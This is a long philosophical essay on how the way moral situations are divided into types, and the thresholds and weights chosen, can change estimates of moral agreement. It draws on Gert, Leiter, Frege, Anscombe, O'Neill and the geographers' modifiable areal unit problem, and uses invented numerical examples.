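# How dividing moral situations into types changes estimates of moral agreement

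## What it means to say that people agree on most moral cases

People often say that humans agree on nearly all moral cases and disagree about only a few, such as abortion or the death penalty. This is a claim about the proportion of moral cases that people judge alike. Calculating that proportion requires deciding what counts as one case, which cases belong together, whether some should count for more than others, and how many people must agree before a case counts as agreed on. The same opinions can look like near-unanimity or widespread disagreement, depending on those decisions.

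The philosopher Bernard Gert used "common morality" to mean the system of rules and ideals that thoughtful people already use, mostly without being able to spell it out. In *How common morality relates to business and the professions*, he wrote that controversial matters such as abortion, euthanasia and the treatment of animals form "only a very small part of those matters on which people make moral decisions". He argued that few people notice this because disagreement is more interesting to talk about than agreement, so people talk about it more and then overestimate how much of it there is. *Moral Disagreement Concerning Abortion* (Gert, 2010) repeats the point and contrasts the "overwhelming majority of moral questions" with a small but important number of disputed ones.

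This is a plausible explanation of why impressions mislead, but it does not supply a figure. If conversation over-represents disputes, anyone who judges by conversation will overestimate disagreement. The size of the error depends on how many matters go undiscussed, which is itself in question. Gert supports the figure with examples, saying that everyone readily condemns harming others simply out of dislike, and that everyone does the same for unjustified deception. The second example is weaker support because calling a deception "unjustified" already condemns it. Gert himself says that people disagree about what adequately justifies a particular act of deceiving.

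### The contrary claim

Brian Leiter, a philosopher at the University of Chicago's law school, seems to reach the opposite conclusion in *Moral Skepticism and Moral Disagreement*, an essay for the National Humanities Center. Drawing on Nietzsche, he argues that two thousand years of moral philosophy have produced no rational consensus on any substantive, foundational proposition about morality. Philosophers still dispute whether the reasons for an action or its consequences make it right. Those who choose consequences disagree about which ones matter, and others doubt that philosophers should look for a criterion of right action at all. Leiter adds that lifelong Kantians, who ground morality in duty and in principles fit for everyone, do not convert to utilitarianism, which judges actions by the welfare they produce, and that utilitarians do not become Kantians either.

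The argument resumed in 2015 on Leiter's blog, where his post *Rosenberg on intractable moral disagreement* invited comments on a *New York Times* piece by the philosopher Alex Rosenberg. Rosenberg had written that moral disputes "seem intractable", in a passage that Chopra (2015) quotes at length in *Political Disputes Are Moral Disputes*. The most sweeping remark in Leiter's thread came from a commenter whom another participant calls Lexington, who wrote that mathematicians agree on an enormous body of propositions and disagree on very few, and that "for moral philosophers it's the reverse". Lexington could think of only one candidate for universal assent, the near-empty proposition that it is wrong to make an innocent person suffer purely for one's own pleasure. A graduate student replied that even this would not get universal assent, because some utilitarians would first want to know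 whether the suffering was greater than the pleasure. Leiter made a narrower claim in his own comment, which links to his paper *Moral Skepticism and Moral Disagreement in Nietzsche* (2009), that there is massive and intractable disagreement about all the foundational questions in ethics.

Other participants took Gert's side. Christopher Morris reported that every student in his introductory course on the ethics of killing agrees that killing people is generally wrong, though they disagree on almost every other topic. Another commenter observed that two philosophers with opposed theories must already agree about violence, theft, contracts and punctuality just to get and keep university jobs.

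Much of this conflict arises because each person is counting something different. Leiter counts foundational propositions. Ralph Wedgwood, replying to him on the National Humanities Center's page, counts concrete cases, and finds that philosophers of different schools agree on almost all of them except the philosophical literature's runaway-trolley cases, in which a bystander must choose who dies. Julian Young, in another reply there, counts general truths such as "parents should care for their children", but concedes that all of these become uncertain in particular circumstances. Rosenberg asks for whole sets of unqualified universal claims that everyone endorses. Philosophers could agree on nearly every real-life case while agreeing on no foundational proposition and hardly any exceptionless rule. The remaining dispute is over which of these to count when asking how much moral agreement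 there is.

The amount of moral agreement matters because both sides of the debate over moral realism, the view that there are objective moral truths, use it as evidence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Disagreement* (2021) recounts that John Mackie held that variation in moral codes is easier to explain by differing ways of life than by distorted perceptions of objective values, while some realists point to convergence on questions people once fought over, such as slavery. Near-universal agreement on some claims, such as that pain is bad, also limits how much moral knowledge a sceptic can challenge by pointing to disagreement among equally able judges.

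### Why a number needs a unit

In *The Foundations of Arithmetic* (*Die Grundlagen der Arithmetik*, 1884), the German logician Gottlob Frege gave the general reason why "most cases" is an incomplete expression. A person given a stone can find its weight without further instruction, but a person given a pack of playing cards and asked to find its number must first be told whether to count the cards, the complete packs or the points in a game of skat. Similarly, one can think of the *Iliad* as one poem, as 24 books or as a large number of verses, but thinking of a thing differently does not change its colour.

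Frege concluded that a statement of number is about a concept. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gottlob Frege* illustrates this with a body of soldiers that is at once 1 army, 5 divisions, 20 regiments and 100 companies. The question "How many?" has a definite answer only once someone supplies the concept. Frege called the choice of what counts as a complete pack of cards an arbitrary stipulation, but he also wrote that someone who looks at the cards with that stipulation in mind may *discover* that there are two packs. So counting is not subjective, although two people using different concepts can report different numbers without contradicting each other.

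Moral cases are hard to count because "case" can mean a single lie, a kind of lie, or an entire issue such as honesty towards patients. Gert moves between "matters", "questions", "situations" and "decisions", but agreement on a large majority of one does not guarantee agreement on a large majority of another.

### Situations, types and weights

A *situation* is a set of circumstances in which someone acts, or could act, in a way that people can judge morally. For example, a buyer asks about a car's brakes, and the seller knows they are faulty. An *occurrence* is a single actual situation at a particular time and place, such as one seller answering one buyer last Tuesday. A *type* is a group of situations that someone treats as one item when counting agreement, such as "lying to a buyer about a safety defect." This type covers many occurrences, as well as situations that could arise but never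 have.

A *partition* assigns every situation under consideration to exactly one type. "Lies to patients" and "lies out of kindness" cannot both be types in a partition, because a doctor's kind lie to a patient would fall under both and be counted twice. *Grain* is how finely a partition divides situations. At a coarse grain, lying is a single type. A finer grain separates lies for profit from polite lies, and an even finer one separates polite lies to hosts from polite lies to colleagues. *Splitting* replaces one type with several narrower ones, and *merging* replaces several types with one broader one.

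The *threshold* is the minimum proportion of people who must give the same verdict on a type for it to be an *agreed type*. Any other type is a *contested type*. The *weight* of a type is how much it contributes to the total. For example, each type can have a weight of one, or a weight in proportion to how often it occurs.

The *share agreed* is then the total weight of the agreed types divided by the total weight of all types:

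S = Σ wᵢ·1[Aᵢ ≥ θ] / Σ wᵢ

Here i indexes the types in the partition, wᵢ is the weight of type i, Aᵢ is the proportion of people who give the most common verdict on it, and θ is the threshold for agreement. The expression 1[Aᵢ ≥ θ] equals 1 when Aᵢ reaches the threshold and 0 otherwise, so the top line adds up only the weights of the agreed types.

Suppose that a survey asks whether four types of lie are wrong or acceptable. The figures are invented.

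| Type of lie | Commonest verdict | A | Occurrences per 1,000 lies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hiding faulty brakes from a buyer | wrong | 0.98 | 40 |
| Saying "so pleased to see you" to an unwelcome guest | acceptable | 0.80 | 950 |
| Telling a dying patient that recovery is likely | wrong | 0.55 | 9 |
| Misdirecting a killer who is looking for a victim | acceptable | 0.92 | 1 |

If each type has a weight of one and the threshold is 0.9, the first and last types count as agreed, so S = 2/4, or 50%.

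### The choices behind the figure

Someone has to settle five things before the formula gives any value: the population, the verdict options, the threshold, the weights and the partition.

Gert and Leiter differ over whose agreement to count almost as much as over what units to count. Leiter looks to moral philosophers because they have reflected longest and under the best conditions. Gert sometimes refers to what everyone thinks, but he defines a unique right answer as the one that all equally informed, impartial and rational persons would prefer. People who answer surveys don't all meet that description. Gert says that disagreement about facts is the most common cause of moral disagreement, and that disputes over matters such as prognosis account for almost all moral disagreement on hospital ethics committees. An estimate of agreement among people who share the facts could therefore be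 far higher than an estimate for actual people, but it is much harder to check because no one can poll a hypothetical population.

The minimum value of A depends on how many verdicts the survey permits. With two options, at least half of respondents must give the most common one, so a threshold of one half would count every type as agreed, whatever people thought. With k options, the minimum is 1/k. Suppose the survey divides "acceptable" into "required" and "optional", and the 92% who would accept misdirecting the killer split into 50% and 42%. Without anyone changing their opinion, A for that type drops from 0.92 to 0.50, the type becomes contested, and S falls from 50% to 25%.

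An undergraduate in the 2015 thread argued that philosophers who all call it wrong to kill innocent babies for fun do not really agree unless they also agree about why, such as because it reduces happiness or because it shows a vicious character. This in effect adds verdict options, since each answer becomes a verdict combined with a reason, and A falls sharply for nearly every type. Scott Hagaman had given the natural reply earlier in the thread, that a person can know that oil and water do not mix without knowing the chemistry. His reply seems right if the question is whether people would condemn or allow the same acts. It is weaker if the question is whether they hold the same moral theory, which is closer to what Leiter was asking.

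In the lying example, lowering the threshold from 0.9 to 0.75 adds the polite greeting to the agreed types and raises S from 50% to 75%. Raising it from 0.9 to 0.95 leaves only the brakes and lowers S to 25%. A threshold of 1 corresponds to Gert's word "everyone", and at that threshold a single dissenter makes a type contested. Mackie, for example, was an error theorist, which means he rejected all positive moral claims as mistaken. One error theorist would turn every type whose most common verdict is "wrong" into a contested type.

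Weighting the types can change S more than any of the above. If we weight the four types by how often they occur and keep the threshold at 0.9, the agreed types contain 41 of every 1,000 lies, so S is 4.1%. If we lower the threshold to 0.75, S becomes 99.1%. The polite greeting has nearly all the weight, so S depends almost entirely on whether 80% counts as agreement for that type.

Anyone who divides situations into types must first decide which situations to include. Gert notes that people dispute whether "So pleased to see you" counts as deceiving if the speaker is not pleased. They have the same doubt about wigs and make-up. If the greeting is not a lie, it is dropped from the table, and the frequency-weighted share at a threshold of 0.9 rises from 4.1% to 82%, since 41 of the remaining 50 lies belong to agreed types. The same difficulty arises for morality as a whole. Gert observes that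 some people condemn contraception, while others hold that it is not a moral matter.

Estimates of agreement also depend on how finely situations are divided. If researchers merge the four types into one and ask whether lying is generally wrong, the respondents may well answer as Morris's students did about killing, which would put S at 100%. Gert's discussion of speed limits also shows the effect. He imagines that each increase of 10 kilometres per hour causes 10, 100, 1,000 or 10,000 more deaths a year in a country. At 10,000, he expects all equally informed rational people to choose the lowest limit on offer; at some smaller toll, he expects them to disagree because they rank lives against freedom differently. Treating "setting a speed limit" as one type gives a single entry, either agreed or contested, while separating the four death tolls gives at least one agreed type, if Gert is right,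 and probably some contested ones.

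## How splitting and merging types changes the share agreed

Dividing Gert's speed-limit question by death toll may change people's answers, but the share agreed can change even if nobody changes their verdict. If each type counts once, splitting a type into several makes the same situations count several times.

### Splitting without changing a verdict

Suppose a partition has *a* agreed types and *c* contested types, each with a weight of one, so that S = a/(a + c). Someone now splits every agreed type into *k* narrower types and every contested type into *m*, using features that make no difference to anyone's verdict. For example, "hiding faulty brakes from a buyer" could become seven types, one for each day of the week. People who condemn the lie condemn it on Mondays and on Tuesdays, so the proportion giving the most common verdict is the same for each of the seven types as it was for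 the original. An agreed type therefore splits into agreed types, and a contested type into contested types. The new partition has *ka* agreed types and *mc* contested ones:

S = ka / (ka + mc)

With the right choice of *k* and *m*, S can equal any fraction between 0 and 1. Write the desired fraction as r/s, where r and s are whole numbers and 0 < r < s. Then set k = rc and m = (s − r)a. This gives rac agreed types and (s − r)ac contested types, which makes sac types in all, so

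S = rac / sac = r/s

The proof requires at least one agreed type and one contested type at the start. It cannot produce an agreed share of exactly 0% or 100%, because the pieces of a split type are always still counted.

Here is an invented partition with three agreed types and one contested type:

| What someone splits | Agreed types | Contested types | Share agreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3 | 1 | 75% |
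| Each agreed type into 33 (k = 33, m = 1) | 99 | 1 | 99% |
| The contested type into 297 (k = 1, m = 297) | 3 | 297 | 1% |

For 99%, the recipe gives *k* = 99 and *m* = 3, but only the ratio of *k* to *m* matters, so *k* = 33 and *m* = 1 work just as well. Splitting every type into the same number of parts leaves the share at 75%. The agreed types don't all have to be split the same way. Dividing only the faulty brakes by day of the week gives nine agreed types and one contested, which raises the share from 75% to 90%.

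The share agreed depends on whether people describe agreed matters in as much detail as contested ones, and they probably don't. Gert observed that people talk more about what they dispute, so a list drawn from their conversations might contain several kinds of euthanasia but only one entry for murder, which would understate agreement. Someone who wanted to defend the consensus could raise the share by listing the theft of cars, bicycles and umbrellas separately.

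These results depend on giving each new type a full weight of one. If the seven daily types split the original weight equally, with one seventh each, the numerator and denominator of the formula would stay the same, and so would S. Weights are *additive* when the weight of a type always equals the total weight of the types it is split into. Weights based on how often situations occur are additive, because the lies told on each day of the week add up to all the lies told. The claim that a share of agreement has no meaning until someone has divided situations into types is therefore right for equal weights but too strong for weights in general.

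### When types cannot be split further

The proof assumes that a type can always be split again. This is true if types contain every situation that could arise, because one can always add another detail, such as the colour of a car. But if types contain only situations that have happened, the splitting must eventually stop, because each type has a finite number of them. For example, people have told a finite number of lies.

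The invented table of lies in the previous section shows how much difference this makes. Suppose the table's 1,000 lies are the only ones, and people judge each lie as they judge its type. At a threshold of 0.9, the two agreed types contain 41 lies and the two contested types contain 959. Splitting the agreed types into single lies while leaving the contested types whole gives 41/43, or about 95%. Splitting only the contested types gives 2/961, or about 0.2%. The share can no longer take any value, but the range is still very wide. Splitting all four types into single lies gives 41/1,000, or 4.1%, the same as weighting by frequency.

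Limiting the length of descriptions would also make the number of types finite, but there are so many possible descriptions of, say, 50 words that the limit would hardly restrict the result.

A more promising restriction is to forbid splitting types by features that make no moral difference. This would rule out splitting by day of the week, although it would require some way of telling which features matter. The share agreed could still change, because a feature can matter morally without changing anyone's verdict. Stealing £2,000 from someone is worse than stealing £1,000, but nearly everyone condemns both. The restriction would therefore still allow someone to create a hundred agreed types by dividing thefts according to the amount stolen.

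### Merging types and pooling answers

If people judge two types differently, their verdict on the merged type is unclear. One method is to pool the answers by calculating what proportion of all the verdicts on the subtypes are condemnations. Pooling can make agreement look like disagreement, or disagreement look like agreement. The following examples are invented and use a threshold of 90%.

Suppose 95% of people condemn taking a stranger's car to sell it, and 95% permit taking one to get a dying passenger to hospital. Both types are agreed, so S is 100%. Now suppose the two are merged into "taking a stranger's car", with an equal number of answers pooled from each. Half of the pooled answers are condemnations, so the merged type is contested and S falls to 0%. People then appear evenly divided about taking cars, although nearly all of them agree about both cases.

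Suppose there are ten types of promise-breaking. Everyone condemns nine of them, in which people break a promise because something more fun has come up. Half of people condemn the tenth, in which a parent cancels to look after a mildly ill child. S is 90%. If someone merges all ten types and pools an equal number of answers from each, the proportion of condemnations is (9 × 100% + 50%)/10 = 95%. The merged type counts as agreed and S rises to 100%, even though people are as divided as before about the parent. If everyone permitted the parent to cancel, 90% of the pooled answers would still be condemnations, which is enough to reach the threshold. Promise-breaking would then count as something people agree in condemning, even though everyone permits it in the parent's case.

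The pooled figure also depends on how many answers concern each subtype. If 19 out of every 20 answers about cars concern taking one to sell, the merged type counts as agreed after all, with about 90.5% of answers condemning the taking. So pooling means choosing how to weight the subtypes within each type, even when the types have equal weights.

Pooling types can reverse a comparison between two groups. Suppose that in one town 95% of people condemn lies for profit and 20% condemn polite lies, while in another town 90% condemn lies for profit and 10% condemn polite lies. The first town is stricter about both. But if 90% of the answers from the first town concern polite lies, and 90% of those from the second concern lies for profit, the pooled rates of condemnation are 27.5% and 82%, and the first town looks far more permissive. Statisticians call this Simpson's paradox. *Problems of Scale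 and Zoning* (Mennis, 2019) connects it with how statistics change when geographers divide a region differently.

A researcher could avoid pooling by asking a general question, such as whether it is wrong to take a stranger's car, but the answers would then depend on which case people imagined. A researcher could also use a strict rule that counts a type as agreed only if people agree about every situation in it, whichever way they judge each one. No disagreement is missed under this rule, but a single contested situation can make a whole type count as contested. The merged type about cars stays agreed, while the merged type about promises becomes contested, which takes S from 90% to 0%.

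### Dividing a scale of harm

In an invented example, acts differ only in the harm they cause, which runs from 0 to 1. Ana condemns every act with harm above 0.50, and Ben condemns every act with harm above 0.60, so they disagree only about acts with harm above 0.50 and up to 0.60. The types are bins of equal width that cover the scale, each including its upper end. Under the strict rule, a bin is agreed only if Ana and Ben agree about every act in it.

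| Number of equal bins | Bins containing disagreement | Share agreed |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50–1.00 | 50% |
| 4 | 0.50–0.75 | 75% |
| 5 | 0.40–0.60 | 80% |
| 7 | 0.43–0.57 and 0.57–0.71 | 71% |
| 10 | 0.50–0.60 | 90% |
| 100 | the ten bins from 0.50 to 0.60 | 90% |

With two bins, Ana and Ben's small disagreement makes the whole upper half of the scale count as contested. Narrower bins confine the disagreement to a smaller part of the scale.

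Under the strict rule, splitting a bin can never lower the share S as long as the weights are additive, meaning that the weights of the pieces add up to the weight of the bin. The total weight then stays the same, so S can fall only if the agreed weight falls. If Ana and Ben agree throughout a bin, they agree throughout every piece of it, so splitting it leaves the agreed weight unchanged. A contested bin adds nothing to the agreed weight, so splitting it can only leave that weight the same or increase it.

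The share in the row with seven bins is lower than with five, but this does not contradict the theorem, which applies only when one partition results from splitting the other. Splitting five equal bins cannot produce seven equal bins. The edges fall in different places, and one of them now runs through the middle of the disagreement, which makes two bins contested.

It also fails without additive weights. The bins in the table can have equal weights because they have equal widths. But if only the contested bin of the ten were split into eleven, and every bin had a weight of one, nine of twenty bins would be agreed and S would fall from 90% to 45%.

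As equal bins become narrower, the share agreed approaches 90%. With *n* bins, the contested ones cover the disputed tenth of the scale and can extend beyond it only at its two ends, so their total width is at most 0.1 + 2/n. With 1,000 bins, for example, the share must be between 89.8% and 90%. This seems to give a figure for agreement that doesn't depend on how anyone divides the scale.

However, the figure depends on the scale. Suppose each harm score is replaced with its square. The acts stay in the same order, and Ana and Ben judge each of them as before, but the disputed acts now lie between 0.25 and 0.36. They take up 11% of the new scale, so the share approaches 89%. Squaring makes little difference here, but another rescaling could keep the acts in order and stretch the disputed part from 0.01 to 0.99. The share would then approach 2%. Ruling out such rescalings requires a reason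 to think that going from 0.2 to 0.3 adds as much harm as going from 0.7 to 0.8.

Scales that people actually use can differ by more than squaring. The death tolls in Gert's example increase tenfold at each step. Suppose the possible tolls run from 1 to 10,000, and people disagree only about those between 100 and 1,000. If each additional death counts equally, the disputed tolls take up 9% of the scale and the share agreed approaches 91%. If each tenfold increase counts equally, they take up a quarter of the scale and the share approaches 75%. The first scale seems more natural for measuring harm, and the second for comparing policies of very different sizes.

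### Infinitely many situations

If there are infinitely many possible situations, calculating the proportion on which people agree without dividing them into types requires an ordering or a measure. Until someone supplies one, the proportion is undefined.

If there is an endless list of agreed situations and an endless list of contested ones, the proportion agreed depends on the order in which the situations are counted, even though the situations and verdicts stay the same. Someone could count 99 situations from the first list, then one from the second, and keep repeating this. They would eventually reach every situation on both lists, and the proportion of agreed situations among those counted so far would settle at 99%. If they instead counted one from the first list and then 99 from the second, they would still reach every situation, but the proportion would settle at 1%.

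Comparing the sizes of the two lists does not help, because their items can be paired one to one. The points between 0.50 and 0.60 on the harm scale can also be paired one to one with the points on the rest of the scale, so in that sense Ana and Ben disagree about as many levels of harm as they agree about.

The answer of 90% is sensible for Ana and Ben because we compare lengths instead of numbers of points. Length is a *measure*, a rule that gives sizes to sets so that the sizes of separate parts add up to the size of the whole. In effect, a measure is a system of additive weights that also works for infinite sets. Anyone who accepts length as the right measure of harm can say that Ana and Ben agree on 90% of the scale without dividing it into bins. Squaring the scores amounts to choosing a different measure.

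If every situation on an endless list has the same weight, the weights cannot add up to one. They add up to zero if each weight is zero, and to infinity if each is positive. So some situations have to count for more than others, and there must be a reason for choosing which.

### The same effect in census and election data

Geographers have studied this effect in real data since the 1930s. Census offices often publish figures for areas rather than individuals, and statistics based on those areas change when someone redraws the boundaries. Geographers call this the modifiable areal unit problem. Wong's *The Modifiable Areal Unit Problem (MAUP)* (2004) credits Gehlke and Biehl with discovering aspects of it in 1934, and Openshaw and Taylor with naming it in 1979. Altaweel's *The Modifiable Areal Unit Problem and GIS* quotes Openshaw's later statement that the areas in many studies are "arbitrary,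 modifiable, and subject to the whims and fancies" of whoever defines them.

Wong uses 2000 census figures for Washington, D.C., to demonstrate the problem. He calculated the proportion of non-white residents in each area, then averaged these proportions across all areas of the same kind.

| Areas used | Number of areas | Average non-white proportion |
|---|---|---|
| Whole city | 1 | 69.2% |
| Census tracts | 188 | 72.4% |
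| Block groups, which are subdivisions of tracts | 433 | 71.8% |
| Postal zip codes | 27 | 56.1% |

Grouping the same residents by zip code instead of tract lowers the average by 16 percentage points. A plain average gives an area with few residents as much weight as a crowded one. Weighting each area by its population would give 69.2% for any set of areas covering the whole city. The size of the effect also depends on what is being measured, since the average proportion of elderly residents varied only between 11.5% and 13.1%.

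Merging areas with identical values can change a plain average over all the areas. Wong says that such a merger causes no scale effect because the merged area has the same value as its parts, but this is true only of the merged area's own value. In an invented city with three districts that are 90%, 90% and 30% non-white, the average is 70%. Merging the first two lowers the average to 60%, which is the splitting result in reverse.

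Most of the research concerns correlations, which measure how closely two quantities vary together on a scale from −1 to 1. Gehlke and Biehl compared juvenile delinquency with monthly rents, according to a list of tables in Manley's *The Modifiable Areal Unit Phenomenon* (2006). *The Effect of Aggregation on Bivariate Statistics*, a thesis chapter, reports that one of their correlations strengthened from −0.502 to −0.763 as they merged areas. It also reports a larger change from Robinson's 1950 work, in which a correlation rose from 0.203 for individuals to 0.773 for states and 0.946 for US census divisions. But merging does not always strengthen correlations. When Openshaw and Taylor tried many groupings, the most common results were at or near the original value.

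Lee, Rogers and Soifer (2025), in *The Modifiable Areal Unit Problem in Political Science*, found that merging units can reverse the direction of a result. In one of their simulations, a variable had a statistically significant negative relationship with the outcome in individual grid cells, but a positive one for most of the larger blocks made from them. They also found that correlations between population density and the 2020 Democratic vote ranged from almost perfectly negative for Idaho's congressional districts to almost perfectly positive for those of Minnesota and Louisiana. The Idaho figure means little, because the state has only two districts and any two points lie on a straight line.

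Election landslides are a closer parallel to the share agreed because they involve a threshold. In *The Geographical Polarization of the American Electorate*, Johnston, Manley and colleagues (2018) counted a county as a landslide if one presidential candidate beat the other by at least 20 percentage points, which means winning at least 60% of their combined vote. In 2000, 1,620 of the 3,115 counties (52%) were landslides, yet more than half of all votes came from the other counties. By 2016, 79% of counties were landslides. In the country as a whole, Hillary Clinton led Donald Trump by only 48.2% to 46.1%, so treating the country as a single unit would give no landslide.

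Dividing types of situation, even into single situations, does not guarantee agreement, because people can disagree about one fully described act. Counties are different because they are groups of voters. Dividing them far enough would leave one voter in each unit, so every unit would be a landslide.

Geographers also have to decide which areas to include. The Hoover index measures how unevenly people are distributed across regions, and *The Problematic Hoover Index* (2025) reports that including or excluding empty regions can change it drastically. Similarly, a list of moral situations can include any number of acts that everyone would condemn and nobody would consider doing. Each of these acts raises the share agreed if it has a weight of one.

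Geographers disagree about how to handle this problem. Mennis writes that it has no solution because it is inherent in grouping data over space, but that comparing several scales can help show the scale at which a process operates. Wong describes repeating an analysis with different sets of areas and reporting the range of results. Lee and colleagues doubt that checking a single alternative proves much, and put more trust in a theoretical reason for choosing one unit. Holt, Steel and Tranmer, in *Area homogeneity and the Modifiable Areal Unit Problem*, argue that the problem arises because statistical models leave out the effects of areas, and that including these effects explains it. Manley goes further and treats the changes in results as information about the data.

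Manley's view suits the harm scale well. The share agreed rises from 50% to 90% as the bins narrow because Ana and Ben disagree only in a small part of the scale. If their disagreements were scattered evenly along it, narrowing the bins would raise the share much less until the bins were as small as the gaps between disagreements. Reporting the share at several bin widths would show this pattern, but a single figure would not.

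Geographers have one advantage over anyone measuring moral agreement, which is that they can count residents instead of areas. In Washington, counting residents gives 69.2% wherever the boundaries are drawn. For moral situations, the closest equivalent to a resident is a single occurrence of a situation, but counting occurrences leaves out situations that people can judge but that have never happened.

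## What makes two situations the same type

To include situations that have never happened in an estimate of moral agreement, we have to count types of situation, and we need a reason to divide situations one way rather than another. Moral philosophy might supply that reason. If philosophers could establish when two situations are morally the same, there would be one correct way to divide them, and nobody could raise the share of types people agree on by listing the theft of cars, bicycles and umbrellas separately. Philosophers have proposed several standards of sameness, though mostly for purposes other than counting.

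### Sameness in every non-moral respect

Under the strictest standard, two situations are of the same type only if they are alike in every respect apart from the moral verdict on them. Few people would object to grouping such situations together. If two broken promises were alike in every other respect, it would be hard to explain how one could be wrong and the other acceptable.

No two actual situations are exactly alike, because they differ in time, place and the people involved. Even if we ignore names and dates and compare only general features, such as what the people wanted and how much they lost, no two broken promises are likely to match completely. If situations must match completely to be the same type, nearly every occurrence is its own type. For situations that have happened, giving each type a weight of one would then amount to counting occurrences, which gave 4.1% in the example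 of the 1,000 lies. For situations that could happen, there would be infinitely many types, and equal weights would give no answer.

Nobody could ask people about such types either, because any description short enough to read omits most details and so fits many different situations.

### Act descriptions and maxims

A coarser standard would group acts by how people describe them, but people can describe the same act in several ways. The philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe raised this problem in *Modern Moral Philosophy* (1958) while criticising Kant. Kant tested an action by asking whether the agent could will its maxim, the principle on which the agent acts, as a law for everyone. Anscombe called this rule "useless without stipulations as to what shall count as a relevant description". She argued that Kant condemned lies without considering that someone could describe a lie more fully, as a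 lie told in certain circumstances. She likewise argued that the utilitarian John Stuart Mill had not noticed that acts of murder and theft also have other descriptions.

In *Modern moral philosophy and the problem of relevant descriptions* (2004), Anscombe's former student Onora O'Neill discusses an example from Anscombe's book *Intention*. By moving his arm up and down, a man pumps water into a cistern, poisons a water supply, poisons the people living in a villa, and kills a group of war criminals. All of these descriptions are true, but they can lead to different verdicts. In *The problem of relevant act descriptions* (2013), O'Neill explains that one principle covers many acts and that any one act falls under an indefinite number of principles. Act descriptions therefore don't divide acts into non-overlapping types. The same act can count as "pumping water", "poisoning a household" and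 "killing war criminals", so someone has to choose one description for each act before counting.

One option is to use the agent's own description. In *Acting on Principle*, O'Neill interprets Kant this way, treating the description in the agent's maxim as the relevant one. Grouping acts by maxim produces a partition if every act has exactly one maxim.

However, this partition depends on how agents happen to think. Suppose two people break a promise to attend a friend's wedding so that they can watch a football final. One acts on the maxim "I will break promises that bore me", and the other on the maxim "I will miss a wedding if my team reaches its first final in forty years". The first maxim covers many situations and the second very few, so people who think in more specific terms create more types. An agent's maxim can also leave out what other people object to. For example, the man at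 the pump might think only about earning his wages.

In *Decision Procedures, Moral Criteria, and the Problem of Relevant Descriptions*, Timmons proposes a different solution for Kant's ethics. Many maxims could fit any one action, so he decides which features a maxim should include by using another of Kant's principles, which forbids treating people merely as means. This gives a reason to ignore the day of the week, but the principle is itself a moral one, and utilitarians would instead choose features by their effect on welfare.

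### Universalizability

The philosopher R. M. Hare held that moral judgements are *universalizable*. Anyone who judges an act wrong must also judge wrong any act similar in the relevant respects. Someone who says "I may break this promise, but nobody else in relevantly similar circumstances may" is contradicting themselves.

Universalizability requires people to judge two situations alike if they are alike in relevant respects, but it doesn't specify which respects are relevant. In *Freedom and reason*, Hare (1963) presents it as a logical thesis from which no substantial moral conclusions follow. For example, someone could consistently condemn breaking promises to friends and permit breaking promises to strangers, as long as they apply the distinction to everyone, including when they are the stranger to whom a promise is broken.

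The philosopher Wlodek Rabinowicz describes a dilemma about the word "similar" in the principle of universalizability. If it means exactly alike, the principle seems trivial. If it means alike in morally relevant respects, the principle is unclear, because nobody has said what makes a respect relevant. He argues that a third version avoids both problems without mentioning relevance. He may be right, but a usable division of situations into types has to ignore some differences between promises and not others, and it is hard to see how a principle that doesn't mention relevance could justify that.

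Some philosophers rely on trained perception to find the relevant features. O'Neill discusses Barbara Herman, who thinks people learn "rules of moral salience" in childhood, which alert them to features that call for moral attention. She also discusses John McDowell, who writes of a capacity to read the details of situations. O'Neill asks what shows that either the rules or the capacity picks out the descriptions that are actually relevant. Relying on trained perception is also a problem for anyone measuring agreement, because people with different upbringings may have learned to notice different things.

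### Gert's ten questions

Gert does list the relevant features. His moral system has ten rules, which prohibit killing, causing pain, disabling, depriving people of freedom, depriving them of pleasure, deceiving, breaking promises, cheating, breaking the law and neglecting one's duty. According to Gert, two violations of these rules are of the same kind if the answers to ten questions are the same for both.

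Here is how the questions apply to an invented case. Maya has promised to drive her neighbour Tom to a job interview. On the morning of the interview she goes to the beach instead, and Tom misses it. The last column shows a change to the story that changes the answer and so creates a new type.

| Gert's question | Answer for Maya | Change that makes a new type |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Which moral rule is being violated? | Keep your promises | She also texts Tom that she is on her way, which is deceiving |
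| 2. Which harms are being caused, avoided and prevented? | Tom loses the chance of a job | Tom takes a taxi and loses only the fare |
| 3. What are the relevant beliefs and desires of the person harmed? | Tom wants the lift and is relying on it | Tom has said he doesn't mind if she changes her mind |
| 4. Does one party have special duties toward the other? | No | Maya is Tom's paid driver |
| 5. Which goods are being gained? | A pleasant day | She spends the day earning a month's wages |
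| 6. Is a violation of a moral rule being prevented? | No | She stays at home and stops a burglary |
| 7. Is a violation of a moral rule being punished? | No | She is punishing Tom for stealing from her |
| 8. Are there morally better alternatives? | Yes, she could go to the beach tomorrow | No, the only alternative is to break a more important promise |
| 9. Is the action intentional, or only done knowingly? | Only knowingly, since letting Tom down is not her aim | She wants Tom to miss the interview |
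| 10. Is the situation an emergency? | No | A passer-by collapses and she drives him to hospital |

Some changes affect several answers but still produce only one new type. For example, when Maya drives the passer-by to hospital, she also prevents a serious harm, so the answer to the second question changes as well.

The list rules out many of the artificial divisions that someone could use to manipulate the share agreed. Breaking the promise on a Monday gives the same ten answers as breaking it on a Tuesday, so the two belong to the same type, as do situations that differ only in the colour of Maya's car.

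Finding these answers is the first step in Gert's procedure for deciding whether a violation is justified. The second step is to compare what would happen if everyone knew this kind of violation was allowed with what would happen if everyone knew it was not. The violation is justified if the first outcome is better, as Stratton-Lake (2005) summarises it in *Common Morality*. Promises would be of little use if everyone knew that people could break them whenever they fancied a day at the beach, but they would remain almost as useful as before if everyone knew that people could break them to get someone to hospital.

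Gert adds that a person who favours one violation must favour every violation of the same kind, although two people can agree about the kind and still disagree about whether to favour such violations. This rule makes agreement easier to count, because anyone who follows it has a single verdict on each type, so nobody has to combine one person's differing verdicts on situations of that type.

### How detailed the answers have to be

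The ten questions do not determine how finely to divide situations into types, because people can answer them in more or less detail. Gert recognises five basic harms: death, pain, disability, loss of freedom and loss of pleasure. The coarsest answer to "Which harms?" would be just the relevant items from this list. A finer answer would include how many people suffer, how badly, for how long and with what probability.

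The number of types depends heavily on the level of detail. If each question had two possible answers and every combination could occur, there would be 2¹⁰ = 1,024 types. With three answers to each question, there would be 3¹⁰ = 59,049. These figures are only illustrative, because the first question has at least ten answers and the questions are not independent.

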